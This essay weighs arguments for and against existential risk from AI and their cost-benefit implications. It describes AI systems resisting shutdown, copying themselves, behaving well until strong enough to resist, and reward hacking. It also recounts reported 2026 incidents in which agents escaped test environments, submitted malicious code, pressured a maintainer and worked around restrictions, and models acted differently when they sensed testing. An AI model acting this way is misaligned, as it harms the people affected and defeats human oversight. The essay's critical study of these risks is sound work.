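*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) sets out the argument that AI poses an existential risk before turning to its critics. The argument begins with the fact that it is difficult to state what one wants. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too.

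Programmers can mistakenly reward a program for something other than what they want it to do. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, and rewarded it for scoring points. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, but not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could steer in circles and hit the same few targets each time they reappeared. It rammed other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

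That failure was harmless and easy to spot. A goal such as "make this company profitable" allows far more solutions that nobody wants, and a more capable system can find more of them. Today's models pose a further problem because their developers do not write a goal into them. They adjust a network until its behaviour earns high ratings, and the network may learn to pursue something that merely coincided with high ratings during training.

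In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a harmless-looking goal could make a system dangerous. His example was a robot built only to play chess. He thought that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, because it could not win games while off. It would also break into other computers to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Bostrom called the general pattern instrumental convergence. Staying in operation, gaining resources, becoming more capable and keeping its final goal unchanged would all help a system achieve almost any such goal.

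Suppose a system gives a finished task a value of 100 and an unfinished one a value of 0, and there is a 10% chance that people will switch it off before it finishes. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 90, and disabling it is worth 100. The system will disable the switch unless its goals include a penalty of more than 10 for doing so. Its makers can add that penalty, but they would also need penalties for the system copying itself, misleading its operator and using every other way round the switch, so they are back to listing everything they don't want.

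A simple example supports the claim that this holds for most goals. A system might face ten possible futures, nine that it can bring about only if it keeps running and one in which it is off. If its goals rank the ten at random, one of the nine will come first nine times out of ten. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they try to train systems to stop when told to. The argument therefore also depends on training producing goals that differ enough from the intended ones to matter, and Omohundro's reasoning gives no probability for that.

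The last step in the argument is that people would be unable to correct the system. When they notice that it isn't doing what they meant, they will try to shut it down or change its goal. Either would stop it from achieving its current goal, so it would resist. A weak system would fail, but in Swoboda and colleagues' version, the system has by then improved itself until it can foresee and counter whatever people try. Gradual progress, without a sudden leap in intelligence, could produce a system just as hard to overrule, though it would give people more chances to find and fix mistakes along the way.

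A capable system might also behave well until it was strong enough to resist. In Pinker's account of *AI 2027*, the AI bides its time until alignment seems to be solved. If that can happen, good behaviour is weaker evidence of good goals. The possibility also makes the argument hard to refute, because a safe system and a patient, dangerous one would look alike from outside. Critics are therefore entitled to ask for evidence for each step of the argument.

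Even if every step holds, the argument leads more directly to a loss of control than to extinction. A permanent loss of control would be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. To kill everyone, the system would also need the means and a reason, such as a use for the land and energy that keep people alive.

People could cause a catastrophe with AI that had no dangerous goals of its own, so objections to the argument about machines' goals don't apply to this danger. Swoboda and colleagues cite researchers who showed in 2022 that a system designed to find medicines could easily generate thousands of potential chemical weapons, some possibly deadlier than any known.

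### Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker argues that people who fear machines will seek power are confusing intelligence with dominance. The two go together in humans, he says, but a designed intelligence "needn't be saddled with ruthless megalomania". In a remark accompanying another essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he accuses writers of AI dystopias of projecting "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, makes a similar point in a passage included in *The Selfish Machine*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. He says that AI systems did not need to evolve a survival instinct because they did not go through natural selection, and that their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

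This is a good answer to stories in which a machine becomes conscious and resents people. In *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan* (Lehmann, 2026), Kaplan, who earned one of the first doctorates in AI, dismissed as "complete and absolute nonsense" the fear that AI systems will come alive, realise that people are exploiting them and wipe out humanity. But Omohundro's chess robot has no resentment or survival instinct. It would protect itself only because it can't win games when it is off. LeCun also assumes that people can set the goals they mean to set, which is the point in dispute.

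Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, doubts that AI will escape natural selection. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* (2023), he argued that competition between companies and between armies will favour systems that deceive others and gain power, because those systems will get better results and spread. Selection by customers could also favour obedient systems. Breeders turned wolves into dogs by keeping the tame ones, and a company whose products ignored instructions would lose business. But buyers can only select against disobedience they can see, so they might keep an agent that got good results and hid how it got them.

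Pinker objects separately to the Midas story, in which a machine does harm by single-mindedly pursuing a goal people gave it. He argues that the story assumes people clever enough to design an all-powerful machine would be foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it, and that a machine able to rewire brains would be too stupid to understand a simple request.

The objection about stupidity does not apply to a machine that understands the request but has learned to pursue something else. Most people know that sex evolved because it produces children, but many use contraception anyway, because knowing this doesn't make reproduction their goal. The objection about testing is stronger, because companies do test their models and might well find a serious flaw. But tests are reassuring only if a system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Companies may also hand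 over control gradually, because each step saves money, without anyone ever deciding to give a machine complete control.

Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that almost all takeover scenarios assume AI systems will be autonomous agents with unified goals or drives, like people. He grants that a model's imitation of deceptive people can be worrying, but denies that the model deceives anyone to serve selfish goals of its own.

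A machine can be dangerous without having selfish goals, just as a chess program can take its opponent's queen without wanting it. But taking control of a society would require a long series of coordinated actions, and a system whose aims changed with every new instruction might never manage that. Boudry's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that today's chatbots could take control. It applies less to the agents that companies now build to work on one task for hours or days, because those agents must keep track of their goal to be useful.

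### Whether a superintelligence would respect human values

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values, such as the belief that killing all humans is wrong. She said so in a 2024 interview that Swoboda and colleagues quote.

She is very probably right that it would know what people value. Language models learn from human writing, and they can already explain ordinary morality quite well. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised this point at a public event there in March 2026 with Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that he asked whether models that learn from human data might be better placed to interpret human goals than earlier kinds of AI. If so, the Midas story is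 out of date in one respect, because a model asked to enrich a king will already have learned that kings have to eat.

Someone can understand very well what people value without caring about it, as a successful con artist does with his victims. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis makes the general point that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The thesis is only about what is possible, so Mitchell could accept it and still expect that a system trained on human writing would probably turn out decent. Whether it would depends on training methods, and nobody can settle that by thinking about the concept of intelligence.

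The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think the orthogonality thesis looks plausible only because it uses a narrow concept of intelligence. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), one of the few academic papers to attack the argument for danger, they say that it combines these premises:

1. AI may become so intelligent that people lose control of it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

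Müller and Cannon argue that the conclusion doesn't follow because the premises use "intelligence" in two senses. In their view, the first premise is about general intelligence, the broad kind that people have, and the second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on one's goals. A machine that had it could ask whether making paperclips was worth doing, and might stop, so the second premise would be false. A machine with only instrumental intelligence could keep any goal, but Müller and Cannon see no reason to think that it would surpass people in the way the first premise requires.

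Defenders can reply by using the instrumental sense throughout. SMI is a matter of performance, and people could lose control of a machine that was merely much better than they are at planning, persuasion, hacking and research. Such a machine could also write excellent papers on ethics, since that is intellectual work too, but it could criticise a goal without giving it up. If its goal was to make paperclips and it judged any change of goal by that standard, it would conclude that changing its goal would lead to fewer paperclips.

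People do sometimes give up a lifelong ambition after reflecting on it, which gives some support to Müller and Cannon. But people usually do so because they also care about something the ambition was harming, such as their family. A machine might or might not have other concerns like this, depending on its training. Müller and Cannon accept that AI with purely instrumental intelligence could still do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

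### Human frailty

If bad design and bad use are the real trouble, perhaps people should work on those and leave superintelligence alone. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty. They put it together from remarks that critics had made in the press, among them the roboticist Noel Sharkey's warning about "the natural stupidity of believing the hype". In slightly shortened form, it runs as follows:

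1. AI poses an existential risk only in combination with human frailty, such as ignorance, recklessness or malice in the people who design, use or regulate it.
2. People can therefore reduce the risk by reducing the frailties that contribute to it.
3. They have good reasons to do that anyway.
4. There is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios about superintelligence.

Swoboda and colleagues think the conclusion does not follow, because finding out which frailties matter most requires studying the disasters they might lead to. Human error plays a part in many plane crashes, for example, but airlines could not have trained pilots to avoid the worst errors if nobody had investigated the crashes.

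They also doubt the first step. Even if several research teams each work carefully, someone might combine their results into something dangerous. A defender can answer that failing to coordinate is a human frailty too. But on that definition every harm from technology comes from human frailty, which makes the first step true but useless for identifying what to fix.

Swoboda and colleagues' last worry is that people may not overcome their failings well enough or soon enough. Geoffrey Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, yet they disagree so widely about the danger that at least one group of leading experts must be fundamentally wrong. People can learn from accidents with most technologies, but Swoboda and colleagues say people would probably get only one chance with superintelligence. This assumes that the first serious failure could not be repaired. Someone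 who thinks people will always be able to stop a failing system will not accept that assumption.

Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge that the argument contains an important truth, because many serious risks from AI would shrink if people dealt with familiar human limitations. Careful testing and honest reporting of accidents would help whether or not anyone builds SMI. That is a good reason to start with such measures, but not to rely on them alone.

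### What AI models did in 2026

In 2026, AI developers and government testers began to report misbehaviour outside the laboratory. In one case, AI agents from OpenAI escaped their test environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Page (2026), in *What AI progress teaches us about human psychology*, takes the incident as clear evidence that misalignment is already a problem, not just a worry for the future.

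In October the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. In a test that July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute said that no harm resulted. When its staff replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often if they told it that its target was a real person with no connection to the test. Yet when they asked the model separately, it often said that such an attack would be harmful.

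The same month, Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, a model had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These are clear cases of misalignment. They resemble the boat that went round in circles, except that the models acted on real websites and, in the institute's test, against a real person. The separate questioning is also relevant to Mitchell's objection, because it showed that the model could say the action was harmful and still carry it out. A grasp of human values was not enough to protect the person it acted against.

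The incidents are much weaker evidence for the later steps of the argument. Getting round a restriction to finish a task is very different from resisting shutdown or gathering power for later use, and people were able to step in afterwards. The institute had also left internet access on and switched the model's cyber safeguards off, so its test does not show how often such things happen in ordinary use. Human extinction would also require far greater abilities, aims that persist for a long time and the failure of every attempt at correction. The reports give no probability for any of these.

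When the institute ran the scenario with newer Claude models, the models attacked less often but said more often that they were being tested. The lower attack rate could mean that Anthropic made them better behaved, or that they behave well mainly when they detect a test. This uncertainty is a problem for Pinker's confidence in testing, but it is not evidence that the models have a hidden plan.

### Expert estimates

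Nobody can work out the chance of an existential catastrophe from past cases, because there are none. Pinker points out that people cannot replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so any figure is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". Experts' estimates cover almost the whole possible range. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, contrasts LeCun, who puts the chance at effectively zero, with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Pinker reports that Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.

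Surveys show how common each view is, though they cannot make such guesses accurate. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked some respondents how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares report that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures. For example, ten answers of 0, 1, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.4%. It would be misleading to say that the typical researcher expected a one in six chance of catastrophe, or to leave out the people who were very worried.

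Wording affected these answers too. Other respondents were asked about catastrophe caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and their median was 10%, twice as high. Yet loss of control is only one way AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways combined. Mentioning it probably brought a particular story to mind and made it seem more likely. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a median that can double with a change of wording is a very rough guide.

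*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reports that 1,580 researchers took part in the 2024 round, that over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, and that 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. Concern may have grown since 2023, but these figures alone don't establish it. In 2023, the share who gave at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording, so the 2024 result could be about the same as the highest 2023 figure.

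If worried researchers were more likely to reply, these shares are too high. Suppose that half of the 15% who answered in 2023 gave a chance of at least 10%, and that the researchers who did not answer would have been only half as likely to do so. The share among everyone invited would then be

0.15 × 50% + 0.85 × 25% ≈ 29%.

Under that assumption, fewer than half of AI researchers would see a substantial risk, but more than a quarter still would. The concern would be rare only if nearly all the worried researchers were among the few who replied, which is unlikely because the invitation was worded neutrally.

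The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI and other dangers, who spent months making forecasts, explaining their reasons and trying to change each other's minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other to move much.

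Superforecasters have earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. The experts knew more about AI, but some had probably chosen their field because the danger worried them. Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to trust the superforecasters less on the speed of AI progress, but it is little evidence of how dangerous that progress would be.

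The surveys also differ in what they count as a catastrophe and by when:

| Respondents | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment from AI, with no end date | 5% |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts, 2023 | The same, through people's inability to control AI | 10% |
| AI experts, persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
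| Superforecasters, persuasion tournament, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Harvard audience, Kestin and Soares, 2026 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | 40–60% before the event, 60–80% after |

The last row is an extreme case of self-selection, since these 89 people had chosen to attend an evening about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Some also changed their answers over that single evening, in which Soares spoke for about 13 minutes before a longer conversation and audience questions. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher estimate afterwards and none gave a lower one. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. Some newcomers may have learned something important, and others may have wanted to agree with the speaker.

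Field tried to find out why experts disagree by asking about their beliefs as well as their conclusions. He emailed 1,090 people with experience in machine learning and got 111 responses, which formed two clusters. Some people saw AI as a controllable tool, expected future systems to have no goals of their own, and thought people could always switch off a system that behaved badly. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop drives to preserve itself and gain control. AI safety researchers averaged 1.29 and other academics 2.93 when rating the claim that people can always switch AI off, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

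People in the first cluster also knew less about the research on the danger. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that advocates should begin by explaining the basic concepts. Unfamiliarity may well partly explain the disagreement, but people who find the danger plausible are also more likely to read about it and to make it their career. His sample was also small, and most of its safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme.

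Field's respondents agreed more about whether researchers should be concerned than about the size of the danger. While 43% thought people generally overstate the catastrophic risks of advanced AI, 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least a fifth of the respondents must have agreed with both statements.

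## How small a risk is still worth attention

The median superforecaster put the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or about one in 260. Governments regulate drinking water and aircraft to prevent deaths that are much less likely than that. Whether a small risk deserves attention depends on how many people it threatens and how much a given effort would reduce it.

### Counting only people alive now

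The expected value of a programme to reduce the risk is

*p* × *f* × *L* − *C*,

where *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *f* is the fraction of that probability the programme removes, *L* is the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* is the programme's cost. Suppose that only people alive today count, so that extinction would cost 8.2 billion lives. Suppose also that the risk is 1%, and that a programme costing $1 billion removes a hundredth of it, lowering it to 0.99%. The expected saving is then

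1% × 1% × 8.2 billion = 820,000 lives,

at a price of about $1,220 each. This is an average over very different outcomes. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 the programme would make no difference, and in the remaining case it would save everyone. If the risk were one in a million instead of 1%, the expected saving would be 82 lives, at about $12 million each.

For comparison, GiveWell estimates that the best malaria charities save a life for about $5,000. US government agencies value an American life at $10 million or more when they write safety rules (Jones 2025, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*). At a 1% risk, the programme saves lives for less money than the charity. At a one-in-a-million risk, it costs over 2,000 times as much per life as the charity, which is close to the most an American agency would pay. An agency that counted only Americans, who make up about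 4% of the world's people, would be paying nearly $300 million per life and would reject the programme.

The programme matches the charity's cost per life saved when the risk is about 0.24%. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, it saves a life for about $3,200, so even their estimate would be high enough for the programme to match the charity if the assumption about *f* were right.

That assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill used the same figure in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), where they supposed that $1 billion of well-aimed spending would remove at least 1% of the risk from AI. It was a guess, and the answer changes in direct proportion to it:

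| Fraction of a 1% risk that $1 billion removes | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 0.1% | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.01% | 8,200 | $122,000 |
| 0.0001% | 82 | $12.2 million |

Researchers can measure how many deaths bednets prevent by giving them to some villages before others. They can't measure how much a programme reduces the risk of extinction this way, because there is only one world and nobody will see the catastrophes that the programme prevented. A programme could even increase the risk, if its safety research helped companies build superhuman machine intelligence sooner.

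### Pascal's mugging

The same multiplication can justify absurd choices if the stakes are high enough. Yudkowsky (2007) named this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, which imagines a stranger who threatens to use magic powers to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people unless paid five dollars. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is already 7.6 trillion, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes 7.6 trillion layers high, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is far larger again. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but the number takes only a few symbols to write, and the probability of the threat doesn't shrink nearly as fast as the number grows. Anyone who simply multiplies the two will pay. Yudkowsky had no solution, but said he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the money.

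In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the problem into a dialogue with the mathematician Blaise Pascal, who values the money in his wallet at one happy day. A mugger who has forgotten his gun promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for the wallet. Pascal puts the chance of this at one in 10 quadrillion, so the offer is worth 100 happy days to him, and he accepts.

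Earlier in the dialogue, the mugger offers to return 2,000 times the wallet's contents, and Pascal reasonably replies that he doubts the man has that much money. A larger promise deserves less belief, and if belief falls as fast as the promise grows, the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer. The mugger then claims magic powers because they have no obvious limit.

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. He argues that people who always maximise expected utility will, in some situations, needlessly end up poor and close to death. *Tiny probabilities of great value*, an essay on the website utilitarianism.net, describes such a situation. The devil visits someone with a year to live and offers a 99.9% probability of ten happy years, with immediate death otherwise. He then offers to multiply the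 years by ten again for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of surviving is less than one in 10^21. Stopping after ten would have given a 99% probability of ten billion years.

The example also shows a difficulty with Monton's rule, since anyone who wants to stop trading must at some point refuse ten times the reward because the odds are slightly lower. Philosophers call the willingness to keep trading "fanaticism", and *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) argues that rejecting it has worse consequences. People who reject it must either rank similar gambles inconsistently or let tiny differences in probability decide their choices. Their choices may also depend on remote events they can't affect, such as those in ancient Egypt.

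A cutoff can go wrong in more ordinary cases too. If a machine will kill one person chosen at random from a city of ten million, each resident's risk is one in ten million. A regulator who assessed each resident's risk separately and ignored any below one in a million would ignore a certain death. To avoid this, the regulator has to group the outcomes before applying the cutoff, and the rule doesn't determine how to group them.

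Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a better reason for ignoring some tiny probabilities, which is that the evidence often isn't precise enough to determine them. Pascal had no basis for saying one in 10 quadrillion instead of one in 10 quintillion, yet whether he should pay depended on that choice. On this view, the cutoff for ignoring a probability depends on the quality of the evidence and need not be the same in every case.

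### Whether the estimates are tiny

These puzzles apply to AI only if the disputed probabilities are tiny, and most are not. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38 trillion times as large as Pascal's figure. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Pascal's mugging*, people misapply the term to any high-stakes case, whatever the probability.

Estimates from other methods are also far from one in a million. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) reports forecasts made by AI systems for the Automatic AI Risks Outlook project. The systems gave a less than 0.5% chance that AI would kill about a billion people by 2030, and a less than 5% chance by 2050. A billion deaths is less severe than extinction, and nobody knows yet how well AI systems forecast such events.

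A sceptic has to be extremely confident about something to put the risk as low as one in a million. The risk would be that low if there were a 1% chance that SMI is possible, a 1% chance that it arrives in the relevant period if it is possible, and a 1% chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives. The arguments that SMI is impossible are too weak to justify a figure as low as 1% for the first step. Someone who gives even odds to each of the first two steps would have to put the chance of the third at four in a million to reach the same total. LeCun, who puts the risk at effectively zero, may be that confident, but few survey respondents are.

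*Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen, 2022) separates the chance that one donor makes a difference from the chance of catastrophe. In the example above, spending $1 billion has a one in 10,000 chance of preventing extinction. A $1,000 donation is a millionth of that sum, so its chance of preventing extinction is about one in ten billion. Under a rule that ignores chances below one in a million, the whole programme is worth considering, but none of its donors has a reason to contribute.

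In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour (2021) takes this further with a mugger who asks for a free pint of beer, appealing to the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect humanity's long-term future. But nobody has any reason to think that buying the pint would help humanity more than refusing. The donor can at least explain how the money might help, and it adds to what other people give. Voters are in a similar position, because one vote very rarely decides an election, and most people don't regard voting as giving in to a mugger. A government deciding on the whole programme doesn't face this problem.

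### Putting a number on it

Others object that the numbers are meaningless, whatever their size. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and others earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Shendruk (2026) replied in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific, as though Hubinger knew something other people don't, but has no data behind it. Gold (2026) made a similar complaint in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. No field has a record of predicting such an event, but most people who hear "10%" from someone with Hubinger's job will take it for an expert estimate.

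Harford and Pinker are both right about how such numbers come across. Geoffrey Hinton, whom Harford quotes, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Pinker mocks Alexander for rating extinction by AI as more likely than Marco Rubio winning the Republican nomination in 2028, and links to a betting market for Rubio's odds. Traders who misjudge Rubio will lose money in 2028, so they have a reason to be careful. But nobody could collect on a bet that everyone dies, and if people survive, that won't prove a 10% forecast wrong.

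Harford thinks exchanging estimates may also be a poor way to start a serious discussion. He tells of planners at a mainframe computer company who forecast the world's demand for computing power but gave little thought to what form it would take. They could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and games consoles. Likewise, a figure for the chance of extinction doesn't show which failure to guard against.

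However, a government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to spend money reducing it. Suppose it will pay up to $10 million to save a life anywhere in the world, and thinks a $1 billion programme would remove 1% of the risk. If it rejects the programme because the risk is too small, it is acting as if the risk were below about 1.2 in a million. But the decision implies a figure only for the risk multiplied by the fraction removed, so a government that rejects the programme because it doubts the research would work has implied nothing about how likely a catastrophe is.

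People can also decide without knowing the exact risk. If $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, the programme beats the malaria charity at any risk above 0.24%. The superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI researchers' 5% are both above that threshold, so they lead to the same choice. If the money removes only 0.1% of the risk, the threshold rises to 2.4%. The two estimates then lead to opposite choices, and no existing method can settle which is right.

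### Future generations

Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Greaves and MacAskill argue that effects on the far future matter most in many of the decisions people make today, a view they call strong longtermism. They take the risk of an AI catastrophe this century to be at least 0.1%. If only people alive now count, spending $1 billion to remove 1% of this risk would save lives at about $12,200 each, which is more than the malaria charity spends per life saved. But if future people count too, then on their main estimate of 10^24 future people, every $100 would do as much good as saving a trillion lives. Even on their most restricted estimate, 10^14, saving a life would cost a dollar.

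Probabilities now matter much less, because the stakes are large enough to outweigh almost any improbability. This makes Pascal's mugging a serious objection. According to *Summary: In Defence of Fanaticism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Greaves and MacAskill count it among the strongest objections to their view and cite Wilkinson in reply.

Thorstad, the philosopher who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion, has a different objection. In *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), he points out that surviving this century is worth much less if humanity will probably die out in one of the next few. Suppose that 10 billion people live in each century, and that every century after this one carries the same extinction risk, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect 1/*r* centuries on average, counting this one. A $1 billion programme that lowers this century's risk by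 one in 10,000 would then have these results:

| Extinction risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Expected lives gained | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 million | $100 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 million | $10 |
| One in a million | 1 million | 1 trillion | a tenth of a cent |

Reducing the risk therefore has astronomical value only if the risk is high now and extremely low afterwards, which writers on the subject call a "time of perils". Someone pessimistic about humanity's chances in general should expect less benefit from reducing the risk this century. Some longtermists think a well-controlled SMI would end the danger, but that is a further speculative assumption.

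Thorstad's objection reduces how much future people add to the programme's value, but doesn't eliminate it. Even with a 10% risk in every later century, the programme is about twelve times as valuable if we count future people as it is if we count only people alive now. Other philosophers deny that people have any duty to bring future generations into existence, and would leave out this multiplier.

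### Jones's calculation

The economist Charles Jones worked out how much a country should spend to reduce the risk from AI if it gives future generations no weight. If a person's life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth up to $100,000 to them, which is more than the United States' annual output per person of about $85,000. Jones also compared AI with Covid-19. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP limiting a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%, though he concedes there is little sense that 4% was the right amount.

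In his model, people choose each year between consuming and spending on safety, and after ten years AI either kills everyone or does not. With no spending the risk is 1%. Half of that is beyond anyone's power to remove, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest. A life is worth 180 times what a person consumes in a year. The best choice is then to spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, or more than $13,000 a person annually, which would reduce the risk to 0.67%. Jones varied one assumption at a time:

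| Assumption | Best spending, share of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Future people count, as many as are alive now | 29.5% |

He then ran the model 10 million times with random values, including a risk anywhere between 0 and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in 33.1% of the runs, mostly when the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. The average depends heavily on the ranges he chose. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

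Jones also gives a quick version of the calculation. The ratio of safety spending to consumption should equal the effectiveness of spending, times the risk, times the value of life:

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Here 0.01 means that spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by 0.01% of its size. The full model starts from the same 1% risk, but its recommended spending is 15.8% of GDP rather than 1.8%, mainly because it assumes spending is far more effective. At the recommended level, 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.275% of its size. Neither effectiveness figure comes from data about safety research, so the model can't establish that either amount is right.

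In Jones's model, the optimal spending is zero when the risk is 0.1%. With the other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk is above about 0.24%. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% is higher than that, but it covers the whole period to 2100, while the catastrophe in Jones's model would occur within about a decade. Spread evenly over the century, their estimate is about 0.05% a decade, which is too low to justify any spending in the model.

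That result also depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion removes only about 0.0012% of the risk, about 800 times less than Greaves and MacAskill assume. If Greaves and MacAskill are right, then even at a risk of 0.05%, that $1 billion would save American lives for about $590,000 each, far below the $10 million at which American agencies value a life.

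## Whether anything useful can be done in advance

The value of preparation is the risk multiplied by the fraction of it that people could remove. If nobody can do anything useful before the machine exists, that fraction is zero, and even a very high risk would not justify spending money now. Altman came close to this view when he wrote that a solution seems less possible the more one thinks about it.

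### Jet airliners in 1925

Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of the objection in a 2023 interview with the Financial Times. He said that regulating the AI models of the day would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925, before anyone had invented them (also reported in Gizmodo's *Meta’s Chief AI Guy Says Don’t Regulate Us*). At a press event in Paris, he asked how anyone in 1930 could have explained how to make a turbojet safe (Taylor, 2023, *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*). He also told TIME that safe AI is a complicated engineering problem that people haven't begun to solve, because they don't have a good design for a superintelligent system (*Yann LeCun*).

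The comparison is good because a machine's safety depends so much on its details. A jet engine needs a casing that can catch a broken fan blade. An engineer in 1925 who wanted to protect future passengers would have known only piston engines and propellers, and might have spent a career making better wooden propellers. Rules based on those propellers could even have delayed the jet, which turned out to be safer.

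TIME's editors noted that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. Airlines could learn from crashes because plenty of people remained to study each one. Nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe this way, though LeCun would answer that a badly designed AI system would fail in small ways long before it could cause one.

The history of aviation also gives less support to waiting than LeCun suggests. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, so an engineer that year could have studied a design on paper. More importantly, some government work from the 1920s was useful in the jet age. The United States passed a law in 1926 that had officials license pilots, certify aircraft and investigate accidents. Britain had set up an accident branch during the First World War. When two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in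 the air in 1954, British investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and varied the pressure until the metal split. Nobody in the 1920s could have designed that test, but Britain already had people whose job was to find out why aircraft crash, and that helped.

LeCun himself has tried to work out in advance how to make AI safe. He told TIME that he had thought about it for years and that developers should hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates them. His objection is therefore much stronger against early regulation than against early research.

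The usefulness of early work also depends on how closely SMI will resemble current models. If it develops out of them, researchers in 2026 can already test something like an early version of it. If it needs a completely different design, as LeCun expects, much of the work on today's models may not apply to it.

### Later chances to step in

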